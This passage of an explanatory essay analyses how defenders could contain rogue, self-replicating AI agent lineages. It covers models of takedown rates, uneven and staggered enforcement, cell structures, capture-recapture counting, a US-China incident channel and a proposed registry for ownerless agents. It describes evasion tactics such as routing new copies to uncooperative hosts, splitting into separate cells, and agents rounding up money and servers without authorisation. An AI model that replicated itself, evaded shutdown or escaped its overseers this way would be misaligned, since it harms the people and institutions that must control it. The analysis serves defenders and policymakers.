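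None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 already directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against actors who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. This helps if someone released the lineage deliberately and prosecutors can find that person.

A lineage can move to another country much faster than governments can negotiate, so RAND's participants wanted a back channel to China. The US and China agreed to create one in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced it alongside a regular dialogue on AI. At the time, neither government had explained what counted as an incident or which agencies would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết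 lập đường dây nóng*.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger for using the channel would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A lineage that quietly rents servers in both countries would not fit either description. The channel would be most useful in a crisis like RAND's, where a credible message that an attack came from a rogue AI could prevent a war.

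### What uneven enforcement does to a lineage

Laws and companies' policies differ, so some copies will be much easier to disable than others. The basic growth equation uses the same takedown rate for every copy, so it doesn't show how much these differences matter.

Suppose a lineage has 1,000 copies, and each starts 0.10 new copies a day. Of these, 950 rent from hosts that cooperate with defenders and face a takedown rate of 0.12. The other 50 use hosts that don't cooperate and face a rate of 0.02. If new copies use the same kind of host as the copy that started them, the population after t days is

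N(t) = 950 exp(−0.02t) + 50 exp(0.08t)

| Day | Exposed copies | Sheltered copies | Total | Average takedown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 11.5% a day |
| 15 | 700 | 170 | 870 | 10.1% |
| 30 | 520 | 550 | 1,070 | 6.9% |
| 60 | 290 | 6,100 | 6,400 | 2.4% |

At the start, defenders disable 11.5% of the copies a day and the lineage replaces only 10%, so the population shrinks for about two weeks. It then grows, and by day 60 it is more than six times its original size, although defenders are working just as hard on each group as before.

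Defenders would do better to persuade the remaining hosts than to step up enforcement at the cooperative ones. Doubling the takedown rate at the cooperative hosts to 0.24 would wipe out nearly all the exposed copies by day 60, but it would reduce the total population by less than 5%. Raising the takedown rate of the sheltered copies to 0.12 requires only five extra takedowns a day at the start, compared with about 600 a day on day 60.

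Defenders might not notice the problem in time, because if they can count only the exposed copies, they see a 70% decline over the 60 days. Ecologists often estimate populations of animals that hide by sampling them twice and counting how many appear in both samples. Suppose payment tracing finds 200 copies, a search of hosts' records finds 150, and 30 copies appear on both lists. The search found 15% of the copies that payment tracing found. If it also found 15% of the rest, the 150 copies on its list imply a population of about 1,000. Copies that are good at avoiding both methods make this estimate too low, so defenders should treat it as a minimum.

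The growth in the table depends heavily on inheritance. If each new copy had a 95% chance of ending up with a cooperative host, no matter which copy started it, the lineage would eventually grow by only 0.24% a day and take almost 300 days to double. An intelligent agent could strengthen inheritance by noticing which copies survive and sending all new ones to the same hosts. Defenders can make that harder by not revealing how they found a copy.

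Staggered enforcement can have a similar effect to uneven enforcement. If 1,000 copies are spread equally over five hosts, and a sweep disables 90% of the copies at each host, 100 copies remain when all five hosts act together. If one host acts first and half the copies at the other four move out of reach before those hosts act, 460 remain, not counting new copies. Most of those 460 are where defenders can't easily reach them.

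It can therefore be worth waiting a few weeks for every host to be ready. In the simple growth equation, a sweep that removes 90% of the copies leads to the same population on any later date whether it happens now or next month. But the copies keep doing harm in the meantime, and they may become too numerous for the team to handle, or the agents may learn about the plan. If the copies are attacking hospitals, the first host shouldn't wait for the other four.

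### Whether separate cells would make a lineage impossible to eliminate

A lineage divided into separate cells would resemble many insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments struggle to eliminate completely even at enormous expense. According to Hyperdimensional, groups of agents could spread over dozens of cloud companies, which would make them extremely hard to dismantle.

Suppose defenders have a chance q of destroying each cell within a year, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all n cells is

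q^n

If each of 50 cells independently has a 95% chance of being eliminated, the chance of eliminating all of them is under 8%. Even at 99% per cell, it is only about 60%. One surviving cell can start replacements, whereas human insurgents have to find, persuade and train new members.

But cells that are truly separate give up a lot. They can't pool their money for a $240,000 server or warn each other about an informant. Any contact gives investigators something to follow. If each cell that defenders find leads them to r others on average, one lucky discovery exposes

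1/(1 − r)

cells in total, as long as r is below 1 and the leads don't overlap. An r of 0.5 gives two cells and an r of 0.9 gives ten. Above 1, a single discovery could expose most of a large network.

ITWeb reports that the July agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, set up personal mailboxes, and began signing their messages cryptographically after some agents impersonated others. Such signatures would make it harder to infiltrate a lineage the way security companies infiltrated the Sality botnet, which accepted any machine that answered correctly. But all those messages went through one shared channel, and defenders who found such a channel in a lineage could learn about hundreds of agents at once.

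Copies of one model are also much more alike than human insurgents are. They may choose similar hosts, write similar code and fall for the same trap, so a method that finds one cell could find many. The independence assumption therefore understates defenders' chances, unless the lineage uses several different models.

The comparison with insurgencies is a convincing reason not to expect complete elimination. It gives much less reason to expect a lineage to grow, since a government can keep an insurgency small for decades without ever catching its last member. Keeping a lineage too small and poor to do serious damage would usually be enough, except when it has an ability so dangerous that even one cell could cause a catastrophe.

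### Registering ownerless agents or banning them

Defenders would identify rogue agents more easily if lawful ones had to identify themselves. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and wants to give them a place in the legal economy. He compares a complete ban, which could push lawful agents into crime, to the War on Drugs.

Under Ball's proposal, every agent would have a permanent identifier, somewhat like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a responsible human. An agent with no responsible human could still trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Ball would also restrict what these agents can do in the physical world, for example by stopping them from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

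The system would have to allow anonymous human speech. People could still have anonymous social media accounts, perhaps after proving they were human without revealing their identities, but they probably couldn't rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

Ball is undecided about whether identifiers should cover individual agents or whole families of models. With family identifiers, crimes by some agents could lead to a worldwide ban on every ownerless agent that runs the same model. The threat of a ban might give AI agents that do research at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. But a ban would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and a criminal could use it against a rival company by committing crimes with that company's model.

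A register of ownerless agents would help investigators by making rogue agents a larger share of the unregistered ones. If there were 10,000 lawful ownerless agents and 100 rogue ones, about 1% of ownerless agents would be rogue. If 90% of the lawful ones registered and none of the rogue ones did, about 9% of the unregistered agents would be rogue. But a rogue lineage might also register and behave well until it had saved enough money to do something else.

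Blacklisting also fails if an agent can simply get a new identifier. The register could require a deposit that a criminal agent would lose. If a crime brings in a gain G and the agent has a chance p of getting caught, a deposit D deters it only when

pD > G

If a crime is worth $500 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the deposit has to exceed $2,500 to deter it. The agent from the earlier examples, which has $32 left each week, would need a year and a half to save that much. A deposit that large could therefore keep out the honest agents that the register is meant to admit.

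The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Drug users can't buy the same product legally, so a ban leaves them with illegal sellers, but someone who wants an agent to write code can easily hire one that has a responsible owner. Banning only ownerless agents would therefore take little from their customers. It would also solve much of the problem of getting authority to act, because a court could order a host to close an ownerless agent's account without evidence of any other crime.

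Legalising ownerless agents could also enlarge the authorised population that, in Cadotte's model, keeps producing unauthorised copies. One reader of Ball's essay calls it outrageous for people in the industry to describe the outcome as inevitable. That is a fair complaint about responsibility, but open-weight models are already public and some people say they intend to release such agents, so a ban would not stop all of them.

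Requiring a responsible human for every agent seems better, on balance, than licensing agents that have none. Penalties could fall mainly on people who knowingly release or host ownerless agents. An agent whose owner died could have a month to find a new one before its host shut it down, which would give it a lawful alternative to hiding. The requirement would still push some agents towards crime, as Ball fears, and would need most of the same identification system.

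That system doesn't exist, and Ball doubts that the US government could build it or that the public would trust it to do so. The payment system couldn't enforce the register, because, as Allen and colleagues note, anyone can create a cryptocurrency account without registration or identification. The companies that sell computing power to agents would have to check the identifiers, including companies that now attract customers by not asking who they are.
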